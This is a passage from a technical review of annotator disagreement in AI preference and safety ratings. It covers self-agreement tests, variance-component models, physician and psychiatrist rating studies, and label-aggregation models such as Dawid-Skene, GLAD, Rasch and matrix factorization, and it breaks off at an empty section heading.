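Another small test shows a clearer contrast between the two kinds of agreement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight annotators to rate how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. They rated overall similarity first, and similarity of meaning and of form a day later. In each round they saw three of their pairs again, in reversed order and with at least 12 other items in between.

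| What annotators rated | Repeats with exactly the same rating | Repeats within one point | Pairs of annotators within one point | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78.1% | 0.373 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 81.5% | 0.329 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84.1% | 0.606 |

Annotators were most consistent with themselves when judging meaning, where their agreement with each other, measured by alpha, was lowest. Qiu and colleagues conclude that judgments of overall similarity and meaning are more subjective than judgments of form. However, the evidence is limited. Both rounds together took about an hour, so annotators could have remembered their earlier answers, and even a perfect score on 24 repeats is compatible with a true consistency rate of about 88%.

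In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators scored 1,000 texts from 0 (purely factual) to 100 (purely the author's opinions). Four months later, two of them scored 250 of the texts again. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than with each annotator's own first scores (0.579 and 0.419).

The choice of texts explains much of this. For 220 of the 250, one annotator's original score had been more than 50 points away from the average of the other two. Such a selection picks out texts on which somebody gave an unusual score, and unusual scores tend to move back towards normal the second time. Over all 1,000 texts, the first scores of the two annotators had a correlation of 0.627, so the second round mostly returned them to their usual level of agreement. Even so, if settled differences of opinion had caused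 their extreme disagreements, the two would have gone on disagreeing. (The third annotator, who used the ends of the scale most, didn't return, so that person's disagreements had no chance to reappear.)

Both annotators recognised some of the texts but said they didn't remember the scores they had given. One thought that reading several opinionated texts in a row had made them look for signs of objectivity in the next. Gailit and colleagues had shown the texts in random order, so the same text could follow quite different ones in the two rounds. An annotator could therefore contradict an earlier score without making a careless mistake or changing their opinion.

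Self-agreement can also vary within one task. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert annotated each myth three times, five weeks to ten months apart. The kappa between rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had devised them. In two of the myths, the expert often started the same label one step earlier or later than in another round, which random slips wouldn't produce. A study of one person can't show how common this is, but developers who ask for several kinds of judgment per item should probably calculate self-agreement separately for each kind.

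### Answers without a settled preference

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave answers that looked almost random. They seemed to have had no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that something similar happens when annotators judge AI answers, and they distinguish four types of response:

- A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it.
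- A constructed preference is a judgment that the annotator assembles on the spot, and that might come out differently if other considerations came to mind.
- A measurement artifact results from a fault in the process, such as a confusing scale or an annotator who didn't read the answer.
- A genuine preference reflects what the annotator values, though it may not be fully settled.

They looked for these in two data sets, both of which use scales of about 100 points. PRISM contains people's scores for AI answers in conversations, and PluriHarms contains 100 annotators' ratings of how harmful requests to an AI system are. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of requests with similar meanings that the same annotator had rated. A similarity of 1 means that two requests are the same. The researchers set the minimum at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody had rated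 the same request twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences.

| Data set | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's rate | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% | 23.7 points |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% | 16.3 points |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by more than 58 points on average to produce a mean of 23.7. In a robustness check in the same paper, also with a minimum similarity of 0.9, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent, which fits the other two figures better.

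Neither percentage measures self-agreement, because the annotators were often scoring different answers. An annotator who gives 80 to a good answer and 30 to a bad answer to the same question has not contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical requests, but only 65 also had identical answers.

In 44 of the 65 pairs, the answers also came from the same AI system. Ghafouri and colleagues classified these 44 by hand:

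- They counted 25 (57%) as non-attitudes. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- They counted 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. Asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, an AI system gave a neutral reply, which the same person scored at 87 and 54. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive.
- They counted 4 (9%) as measurement artifacts. One annotator gave 47 and 1 to an answer that merely repeated the user's question.
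- They counted one (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference. It concerned an AI system that agreed with a political statement, and the scores were 63 and 85.

The greeting scores are good evidence that some ratings mean very little. But the percentages describe only contradictions, and the paper doesn't report how many identical repeats received consistent scores, so readers can't calculate how often PRISM annotators contradict themselves. The researchers classified all 18 contradictions about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but this result follows partly from their method, because they used that category when they couldn't think of a plausible preference, which is nearly always the case for a greeting. They acknowledge that other people might classify borderline cases differently.

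### Similar requests and harm ratings

The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from just seven pairs of requests, each rated by 90 to 100 people. The researchers judged that only three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words. In the other four, one request was worse, so annotators should have scored the two differently. By the paper's coding, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons were cases where the annotator had correctly given the worse request a much higher score. A similarity threshold of 0.7 is evidently too loose to identify repeats of the same question.

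The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. Annotators' two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But on average, annotators scored the first wording 15 points higher, so they may have seen a real difference that the researchers considered superficial. For the four unequal pairs, a single researcher decided which version should score higher, and 7.9% of comparisons went the other way by more than 15 points.

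Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent annotators are more lenient. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes and calculated how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme, compared with random selections of the same person's scores. Most annotators' scores varied less within themes than in the random selections. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. Demographic and psychological traits explained very little of the inconsistency.

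This measure doesn't use repeated questions. Suppose one annotator gives 90 to every request about hacking, while another gives 20 to a computer security student and 90 to a would-be thief. The second annotator's scores vary more, so the measure makes that person look less consistent. But the two may just disagree about whether context excuses a request. If so, the 13-point gap is at least partly a difference in values, and an analyst who treats it as a difference in reliability makes the mistake the paper warns against.

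In the paper's best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues used the same measure to remove the high-inconsistency annotators, and the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. In their simulations, five annotators voted on each request, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts flipped relative to the full pool when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. With five voters, some verdicts would flip whichever half the researchers removed, and a comparison with randomly chosen halves would have shown how many. The 18.6% figure shows that harm verdicts depend heavily on who votes, but it doesn't show that the removed annotators lacked genuine preferences.

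### Objections to the argument

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that better models of noise exist, such as those that give each annotator a separate error rate, but argue that these aren't enough because the four types of response need different treatment. For example, a judgment that depends on wording carries some information about values, but a score for a greeting carries none. They add that a standard noise model handles errors poorly when they lean towards leniency. The first argument is convincing, but the second relies on the doubtful measure of inconsistency.

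Random slips average out over many annotators, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that errors don't average out when the wording of a request biases many people in the same direction.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain all the inconsistencies. The authors report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, and that they varied with the content and wording of the requests. However, an annotator can pass an attention check and still lose concentration later.

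The authors also respond to two practical objections. One is that repeats cost too much, and they reply that even a small set is useful. The other is that human feedback will matter less as developers turn to automatically checkable tasks and synthetic data, and they reply that developers still need it for safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across data sets, or whether filtering out inconsistent answers would improve a reward model.

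An inconsistent annotator may also have a real but weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train on the preference of someone who would choose A 75% of the time. That person would agree with themselves on only 62.5% of repeats, so excluding everyone whose self-agreement is below 70% would discard a real preference.

### What repeats miss

Asking the same annotator again doesn't reveal mistakes they repeat, such as believing that antibiotics cure colds, so the 34% of pairs with "opposed views" in the worked example could include people who disagree about a fact.

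The test also misses stable differences in how people read a criterion such as "helpful". For example, the annotators in the similarity study may have had different but stable ideas of when two answers mean the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for such differences by interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the criteria. They also suggest differential item functioning analysis, a standard technique from psychological testing that finds questions that otherwise similar people from different groups answer differently. A simpler first step is to define the disputed word and ask again. If annotators who disagreed about which answer was more "helpful" agree once the form defines the word as "gives the facts that the user asked for", the original disagreement was probably about the word.

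## Dividing the variation between questions, annotators and their pairing

Repeat tests separate slips from lasting differences between annotators. Some lasting differences hold on every question, as when one annotator is stricter than everyone else, and others appear only on certain questions. Analysts can estimate how much each kind contributes by splitting the variation in labels into variance components, each the share due to one source.

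### Five sources of a label

Chew and colleagues adapt a model that psychologists and survey researchers have long used for test scores and interview answers. They trace a label to five sources:

- The shared truth is the reading of a question that the annotators have in common.
- Question difficulty makes a question hard for everybody, as when the faulty line of a proof looks routine.
- Stable annotator tendency affects a person's labels on question after question. For example, someone who knows little medicine may keep marking true health claims as false.
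- Momentary noise covers slips, such as marking "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true in one session and false in the next.
- The pairing term describes how one annotator reads one question. One person may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive, while another never does.

*Noise*, a 2021 book about professional judgment by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, uses a similar vocabulary. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) summarises its terms. Level noise, the difference between people's average judgments, corresponds to annotator tendency. Pattern noise is variation in how individuals respond to particular cases. Its stable part corresponds to the pairing term, and its temporary part, occasion noise, corresponds to momentary noise.

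The word "noise" fits the disagreement when two doctors give different advice about the same chest pain, because the patient wants the right advice whoever is on duty. When people choose between two comic poems, stable pattern noise is just taste, so the word is misleading.

Authors also calculate pattern noise in different ways. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, start with a formula that measures how much the average label varies between questions. They point out that this formula would give 0.49 even if everyone agreed that 60 of 100 sentences were plausible and 40 were not. Their replacement measures how much the amount of disagreement varies between questions, so it would give zero for case D, where every question splits 60/40. Comparing pattern noise across papers therefore requires checking which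 formula each one uses.

### How a mixed-effects model works

Every label belongs to both a question and an annotator. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, note that most analyses of annotator differences don't account for both groupings. An analysis that ignores annotators treats 20 labels from one strict person as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

A mixed-effects model gives each question and each annotator an adjustment, called a random intercept, which moves their labels up or down. It can also give an adjustment to each pairing of the two:

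y(i, j, t) = m + Q(j) + A(i) + P(i, j) + e(i, j, t)

Here y is the label that annotator i gives to question j on occasion t, and m is the overall average. Q, A and P are the adjustments for the question, the annotator and their pairing, and e is momentary noise. The model assumes that each kind of adjustment follows a bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates how wide each curve is. If the adjustments are independent, their variances add up to the total:

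V(y) = V(Q) + V(A) + V(P) + V(e)

The model is called "mixed" because it can also include fixed effects, such as text length, which are the same for everybody. For yes-or-no labels, analysts usually model the log-odds of a "yes" as m + Q + A + P and treat each label as a random draw with the corresponding probability.

The variances come from comparing pairs of labels:

| Two labels from | Their covariance |
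|---|---|
| Different annotators, same question | V(Q) |
| Same annotator, different questions | V(A) |
| Same annotator, same question, two occasions | V(Q) + V(A) + V(P) |

Only the last row requires repeats. Without them, P and e appear only as a sum, and an analyst could move any amount of variance from one to the other without changing how well the model fits. *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others* leaves the pairing term out of its second study because separating it from error would have required the same person to rate each face twice.

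In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, the same person's two ratings of how dominant a face looked had an average correlation of 0.62, while ratings from two different people had a correlation of 0.37. Correlations ignore differences in people's average ratings, so they exclude V(A). Roughly 37% of the remaining variance therefore comes from the faces, 25% from the pairing and 38% from momentary noise. If each person had rated each face only once, the analyst could not have separated the last two, which total 63%. For ratings of gender, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, so the pairing accounts for only about 8%.

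### What the sizes suggest

Chew and colleagues propose a diagnostic based on these components. If questions account for most of the variation in errors, the task probably has one truth that is sometimes hard to find. If annotators or pairings account for most of it, there may be several truths, which a single consensus label would hide.

The division varies widely between tasks. When people rated how appropriate second-language learners' replies were, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) found variances of 0.871 for the replies (62% of the total), 0.145 for the annotators, and 0.391 for the pairing and momentary noise together. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), Leder, Goller and colleagues had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 faces, and found that private taste made up 75% of taste in the artworks but 40% in the faces.

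What the question component means depends on what y measures. In raw ratings like those of the learners' replies, a large question component mostly means that annotators agree about which replies are better. It is evidence of difficulty only when y records mistakes or something close to them. Even then, it shows how much questions differ in difficulty, not how difficult they are. In case D, annotators have a 40% chance of error on every question, so the question component of errors is zero, although difficulty causes all the disagreement.

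The annotator component is ambiguous too. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* notes that a person who gives high ratings may find more voices attractive or may just use the scale differently. It therefore counts only the pairing component as individual taste.

When annotators choose between two answers, the variance components depend on which answer is called A. In case S with 10% slips, A was always the longer answer, and differences between annotators made up 0.154 of a total variance of 0.244. If developers instead assign the label A at random, everybody will choose A about half the time, so the annotator component will fall to zero and its 0.154 will move to the pairing component. Analysts can still recover the annotators' differences by adding the length gap between the answers to the model and letting its effect vary by annotator.

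Maurer and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in offensiveness ratings from 262 annotators. Age and gender had no clear effect on ratings overall, but hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. An earlier analysis of the same data reported overall demographic effects. Maurer and colleagues suggest these effects may have disappeared because their model gives each annotator a random intercept.

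### A test with self-review

Chew and colleagues tried their framework on VariErr, a data set in which annotators later reviewed their own labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs made the second true, made it false or left it open. The annotators could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, which produced 1,933 explained labels.

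At least a month later (Chew and colleagues say two months), the same four people saw all the explanations for each item, with names removed, and marked whether each one made sense. They endorsed 88.6% of their own. This review is close to a direct test of difficulty, because it checks whether annotators accept their earlier answers after further thought. But it isn't a pure repeat test, because the annotators had just read their colleagues' reasons, which could have led them to correct a mistake or to give up a defensible view.

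According to the text of one item, a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as five or six cents each. Four annotators judged from this whether preprints could cost as much as $5. Two answered that the text didn't settle the question, and all four later accepted their explanations. The third answered "true", which everybody rejected, including the person who gave that answer. The fourth answered "false" and later rejected that label, but two of the others thought the explanation for it made sense. Majority approval and self-approval can therefore lead to opposite decisions about the same label.

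Chew and colleagues fitted one model to each standard. In the first, an error was a departure from the consensus, meaning the label with the most endorsements. In the second, an error was a label that its own author later rejected. These are the variances on the log-odds scale:

| Definition of error | Items | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Rejection of one's own label | 0.00 | 1.41 |

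Items matter more under the first definition, while almost all the systematic variation measured under the second is between annotators. The second result shows only that some annotators retract their labels more often than others, though Chew and colleagues take it as a sign that disagreement comes mainly from stable differences between people. By the model's estimates, an annotator one standard deviation below average would reject about 2% of their own labels, and one who is one standard deviation above average would reject about 21%. The annotator with the higher rate could have been careless the first time or unusually self-critical later, and neither would imply that the correct label is different for them.

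The odds that an annotator would depart from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items. For a typical annotator, the probability rose from about 6% to 35%. Yet the odds of annotators rejecting their own label were about a third lower on ambiguous items, with the probability falling from roughly 8% to 6%. Chew and colleagues infer that annotators considered their choices on ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed.

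That may be true, but both results follow partly from how the researchers defined ambiguity. They counted an item as ambiguous if annotators endorsed at least two different labels for it, so every ambiguous item has at least one label that departs from the consensus. An annotator who stands by a minority label also makes the item ambiguous, which builds in a link between ambiguity and self-approval. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that they derived the measure from the annotations and say that it describes where errors cluster, not what causes them.

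Their estimate of momentary noise has a similar weakness. The first model includes two "trials" for each label, but these are two ways of scoring the same label, one of which also uses the explanation. Nobody labelled an item twice, so the difference between trials doesn't measure how much annotators vary from day to day.

### Who accepts whose labels

The diagnostic itself uses a third model, which predicts whether one annotator will accept another's label. It covers 7,710 decisions.

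| Source | Variance (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Item | 0.94 |
| Annotator reviewing the label | 1.16 |
| Annotator who gave the label | 0.02 |
| Pairing of the two annotators | 0.23 |

The average chance of acceptance was about 90%. A reviewer one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 76% of labels, and a reviewer one standard deviation more lenient than average would accept about 97%. Acceptance hardly depended on who had made the label.

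Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits individual truths better than a single truth, but their own criteria support this only weakly. They say that if truths are individual, the variances for the label's author and for the pairing should be much larger than the item variance, and here both are much smaller. The item variance doesn't dominate either, so the result is mixed. Only differences in the reviewers' strictness stand out, and people can share an interpretation but differ in how readily they say that an explanation "makes sense".

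The pairing variance in this table shows whether certain people tend to accept each other's labels across all items, while the pairing term in the original framework describes how one person reads one item. Four of the 16 pairings pair an annotator with themselves, so some of the 0.23 may come from people favouring their own labels. Chew and colleagues list other reasons why pairs of people might agree, including shared training, similar expertise and a common shortcut such as relying on overlapping words. They describe the diagnostic as evidence for human label variation but not proof of it.

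Four annotators are too few to show whether annotators or items account for more of the variation. Four people give very little information about how much people differ, however many items they label. Even if each annotator's strictness were known exactly, a 95% interval for the annotator variance of 1.16 would run from about 0.5 to more than 15, and the item variance of 0.94 lies well inside that range. The group was also narrow, consisting of master's students in computational linguistics and the data set's first author. The items probably don't represent the task as a whole, because they came from a collection that includes only sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

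### What remains when physicians disagree

HealthBench, a benchmark for AI answers to health questions, has far more annotators. Physicians marked whether an AI answer met a criterion from a scoring rubric. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments from 186 physicians. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each combining a conversation, an answer and one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

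The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in judgments and the criterion for 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas call this remainder pattern noise plus occasion noise. That overstates the disagreement, because their model has no term for the case being judged. If an answer fails to recommend emergency care and every physician marks it down, much of that variation goes into the remainder even though the physicians agreed.

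The paper's other figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians grading the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no judgments, the variance within cases is half that rate, or 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.181. After subtracting the variance due to physicians' general leniency, disagreement about particular cases accounts for about 58% of the total. The other 23 percentage points of the remainder reflect differences between cases on which physicians agreed.

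Nobody can divide the 58% between lasting opinions and momentary noise, because no physician graded the same case twice. Two physicians who disagree about whether an answer expresses enough caution may both hold firm views, or both may have found the answer borderline and might grade it differently another day.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20–40% of the remainder. They base this on a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. Grading an AI answer is a different task, so the estimate is little more than a guess. They say the highest priority should be to test how often physicians agree with their own earlier grades.

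Each criterion applied to many cases, so the effect of pairings can be partly estimated from the data. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for the pairing of physician and criterion, half of the criterion's share of the variation moved to that term and the remainder was unchanged. This suggests that physicians differ consistently in how they interpret a criterion, and that these differences matter more than differences in general leniency.

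Most attempts to predict which cases would cause disagreement failed. Medical specialty helped very little, and a model that used numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance. Missing information was more useful. In a separate process, physicians had tagged some of the conversations according to the kind of uncertainty they contained, which allowed a comparison of 8,526 cases:

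| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Underspecification, in the last row, more than doubled the odds of disagreement. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, although the 95% interval for its odds ratio (0.82 to 1.25) is consistent with a modest one. Physicians may easily agree that an answer should express uncertainty, even when none of them knows the best treatment.

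The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so missing context can't account for most of it. Some of the effect may come from criteria that are hard to apply, because the regression has no term for the criterion and disagreement was highest (30%) in the group of cases about whether an answer sought more context. Physicians can also agree about the state of the evidence and still want different amounts of caution, so the result for medical uncertainty doesn't mean that the remaining disagreement is noise.

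### Psychiatrists with different standards

Individual standards were much more visible in a study of mental-health advice. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses on five-point scales for eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing the scales.

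They still agreed poorly. The study reports the intraclass correlation (ICC), which here is the share of the variance that belongs to the responses:

ICC = V(Q) / [V(Q) + V(A) + V(P) + V(e)]

It ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.295 for "active listening". The researchers regard anything below 0.40 as poor.

Much of the disagreement about boundaries was level noise. One psychiatrist, Rater A, gave an average score of 3.8, and another, Rater C, gave 2.1. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), so A's score hardly helps to predict C's, even though, as Jafari and colleagues stress, C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4. Krippendorff's alpha for this quality was −0.203, which the researchers interpret as one psychiatrist scoring high when the others scored low. The gap between their averages is a more likely explanation, because the ICC was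 slightly positive, which means their scores weakly rose and fell together.

Interviews showed why the psychiatrists disagreed, which the scores alone could not. C gave high marks for boundaries only if a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, the third psychiatrist cared most whether a response would lead someone to seek help, and C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists have coherent but incompatible clinical frameworks.

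The interviews make this plausible for boundaries, but some of the other evidence is weaker. The researchers argue that C's framework was consistent because C also gave the highest scores for potential harm. However, the paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale in one place and as the most harmful in another. If 5 was the best, C considered the responses the least harmful. The psychiatrists explained their ratings after finishing them, so they may have made their reasons sound tidier than they were. Each psychiatrist rated each response once, so we don't know how consistently they would rate the same response again. Three people are also too few to show how common each framework is among psychiatrists.

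The contrast with HealthBench may come as much from the questions as from the experts. HealthBench physicians decided whether an answer met a specific criterion, and differences in their general leniency explained little of the variation. The psychiatrists scored broad qualities, so each had to decide what good boundaries require. If the researchers had told all three psychiatrists to require a statement that the response came from an AI, their boundary scores would probably have differed less, but A and C could still have disagreed about whether the rule was a good one.

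## A model that estimates difficulty and hidden preferences together

Variance components measure how much annotators differ, but an analyst also needs to know which answers the annotators regard as right. Several statistical models estimate this from a record of who gave which answer. Some assume that every question has one true answer and treat any other answer as an error, while others assume no true answer. The Subjectivity-and-Difficulty Response (SDR) model, which Jin and Zhu developed with Mark Carman and Wray Buntine in 2018, combines one model of each kind.

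### An error table for each annotator

The 1979 Dawid-Skene model assumes that each question has one true answer, which nobody has recorded. For each annotator, it estimates a table of error rates that lists how often that person gives each label for each possible true answer. It also estimates how common each true answer is.

In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which three annotators label an item that belongs to category 1 with probability 0.2 and to category 2 with probability 0.8.

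| Annotator | Label given | Chance of that label if category 1 is true | Chance of that label if category 2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Second | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Third | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

For category 1, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For category 2, it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Category 2 therefore has a probability of 89%, although two of the three annotators chose category 1. This is partly because category 2 is more common, but its probability would still be 66% if the categories were equally common, because the third annotator is more reliable than the other two.

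In practice the analyst starts with neither the error tables nor the true answers. Dawid and Skene estimate both with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the tables and estimating the answers. The analyst first treats the majority vote as the truth and fills in each annotator's table by counting how often their labels match it. The tables then give new probabilities for the true answers, as in the example, and the analyst counts again with those probabilities as weights. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing, though they may settle on a local optimum rather than the best solution overall.

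Xu and Jurgens report that models with full error tables typically outperform simpler ones, but the tables need a lot of data. With five possible labels, each table has 20 free probabilities, so an annotator who labels 20 items supplies an average of one label per probability. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018), in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods*, call this the model's main drawback. They describe later versions that group annotators into communities with similar tables, so that the table of someone who labeled few items can be estimated partly from other members' labels. These versions still assume that each item has one true answer for everybody.

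### Ability and difficulty

Dawid-Skene assumes that an annotator is equally reliable on every question with the same true answer. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), dropped that assumption in a model called GLAD, short for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties". GLAD has one number for each annotator's ability, a(i), and one for each question's easiness, b(j), which is always positive:

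P(annotator i is right about question j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(i) × b(j)))

An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when the easiness is 1 and 62% of the time when it is 0.25. As the easiness approaches zero, everyone's accuracy approaches 50%. An annotator with an ability of zero is guessing, and one with a negative ability is wrong more often than right.

A simulation in the same paper shows why difficulty matters. Fifty simulated annotators labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everybody was right about the easy images. On the hard ones, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad annotators 54% of the time. GLAD inferred the wrong label for 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for majority voting. (The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but majority voting would then almost never fail. With 25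 bad annotators for each good one, it would fail on roughly a tenth of the images, so the ratio is probably the wrong way round.)

The bad annotators label about 77% of the images correctly overall, because half are easy. Even if Dawid-Skene estimated these accuracy rates perfectly, it would give a good annotator's vote only about three times the weight of a bad one's. On the hard images, it should get about 18 times the weight.

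The advantage also appeared with real annotators. Twenty people judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, a distinction that depends on a small muscle around the eyes. GLAD matched two trained experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority voting.

### Subtracting difficulty from ability

Educational testing has an older formula, the Rasch model, which subtracts difficulty from ability instead of multiplying ability by easiness:

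P(annotator i is right about question j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[a(i) − d(j)]))

Here d(j) is the difficulty. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time at difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 2 and only 12% at difficulty 4. In GLAD, a question with two options can reduce a competent annotator to guessing but can't mislead them. The Rasch formula allows deceptive questions, such as a pair of proofs whose faulty step looks so routine that most people choose the wrong proof. Jin and Zhu chose the Rasch formula for SDR partly because it allows such questions.

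The Rasch model was made for tests with an answer key, and it becomes ambiguous without one. Suppose a question has two options and an annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time. If an analyst swaps the right and wrong answers to every question and reverses the signs of all abilities and difficulties, the annotator has an ability of −2 and is right 12% of the time, but the recorded answers are exactly as probable as before. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by starting the estimation from the majority vote.

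They fitted such models to six data sets twice, once with the true answers and once without. The two versions' ability estimates correlated strongly on five of the six data sets, but their difficulty estimates matched less consistently. This comparison is a useful check on the formula in SDR, although it covers only tasks with expert-confirmed answers.

### The cost of assuming one true answer

Dawid-Skene and GLAD would both fit case S almost perfectly. In this case, 60% of annotators always favour the longer answer and 40% always favour the shorter one. The models would estimate that the longer answer is always the true one, so 60% of annotators are always right and 40% are always wrong. The reverse would fit equally well, with the shorter answer true and the 60% always wrong. Only starting from the majority vote, or assuming in advance that most annotators are competent, favours the first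 solution, so the estimated truth is just the larger group's preference.

GLAD would go further and give the 40% a strongly negative ability. It treats a vote from someone who is reliably wrong as evidence for the opposite answer, so each of their votes for the shorter answer would raise the estimated probability that the longer answer is right. Whitehill and colleagues intended this feature to catch annotators who reverse their labels through malice or misunderstanding, and it worked well in their simulations. But it would also count the votes of people with a minority taste as evidence against the answers they prefer.

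Real safety ratings show a similar effect. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) applied Dawid-Skene to annotators' safe and unsafe labels in two data sets, DICES-990 and DICES-350. The model put more than 99% probability on a single label for 92% of the items in DICES-990 and 98% in DICES-350. It estimated that annotators recognised unsafe items 78–83% of the time but safe items only 50–61% of the time, which is little better than guessing.

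Kohli concludes that the model treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence. That is plausible for safety judgments, but the estimates don't prove it. Kohli acknowledges that the comparison uses the raw vote shares as its standard, and that someone who believes each item has one true label could say the model was working correctly. Wullschleger and colleagues similarly warn that their own models may give annotators with valid minority views ability scores that are too low.

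### Tastes without a true answer

Recommender systems, which predict how much somebody will like a film or a song, have no use for a true answer. Many of them rely on matrix factorization, which Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain with a formula of four parts:

predicted rating = overall average + item's adjustment + person's adjustment + match between person and item

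In their example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and a critical viewer called Joe gives 0.3 less than other people. The prediction is therefore 3.9 stars before considering Joe's taste. To calculate the match between a film and a person's taste, the model describes each film by a short list of numbers, called factors, and each person by a list of the same length. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If *Titanic* scored 1 for romance and 0.5 for spectacle, and Joe scored −0.6 and 0.4, the match would be −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4, and the prediction would fall to 3.5 stars.

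The person's list contains latent preference factors. The algorithm finds the factors, typically 20 to 100, that best predict the known ratings, so nobody has to define romance or spectacle in advance. In Netflix film ratings, Koren and colleagues found that one of the two leading factors had lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end and serious films with strong female leads at the other. Most people rate only a few films, so a model with this many factors could easily fit chance patterns in the data. To prevent that, the algorithm penalises large factor values.

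A mixed-effects model also includes the overall average and the adjustments for person and item, but its adjustment for one pairing of person and item can't be used to predict any other pairing. Matrix factorization builds all the pairings from a few shared factors, so it can predict a person's opinion of a film they have never rated.

However, the model cannot represent a mistake that the person would want to correct. If an annotator repeatedly picks the wrong proof, matrix factorization can only treat this as a preference for faulty proofs.

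### SDR's two stages

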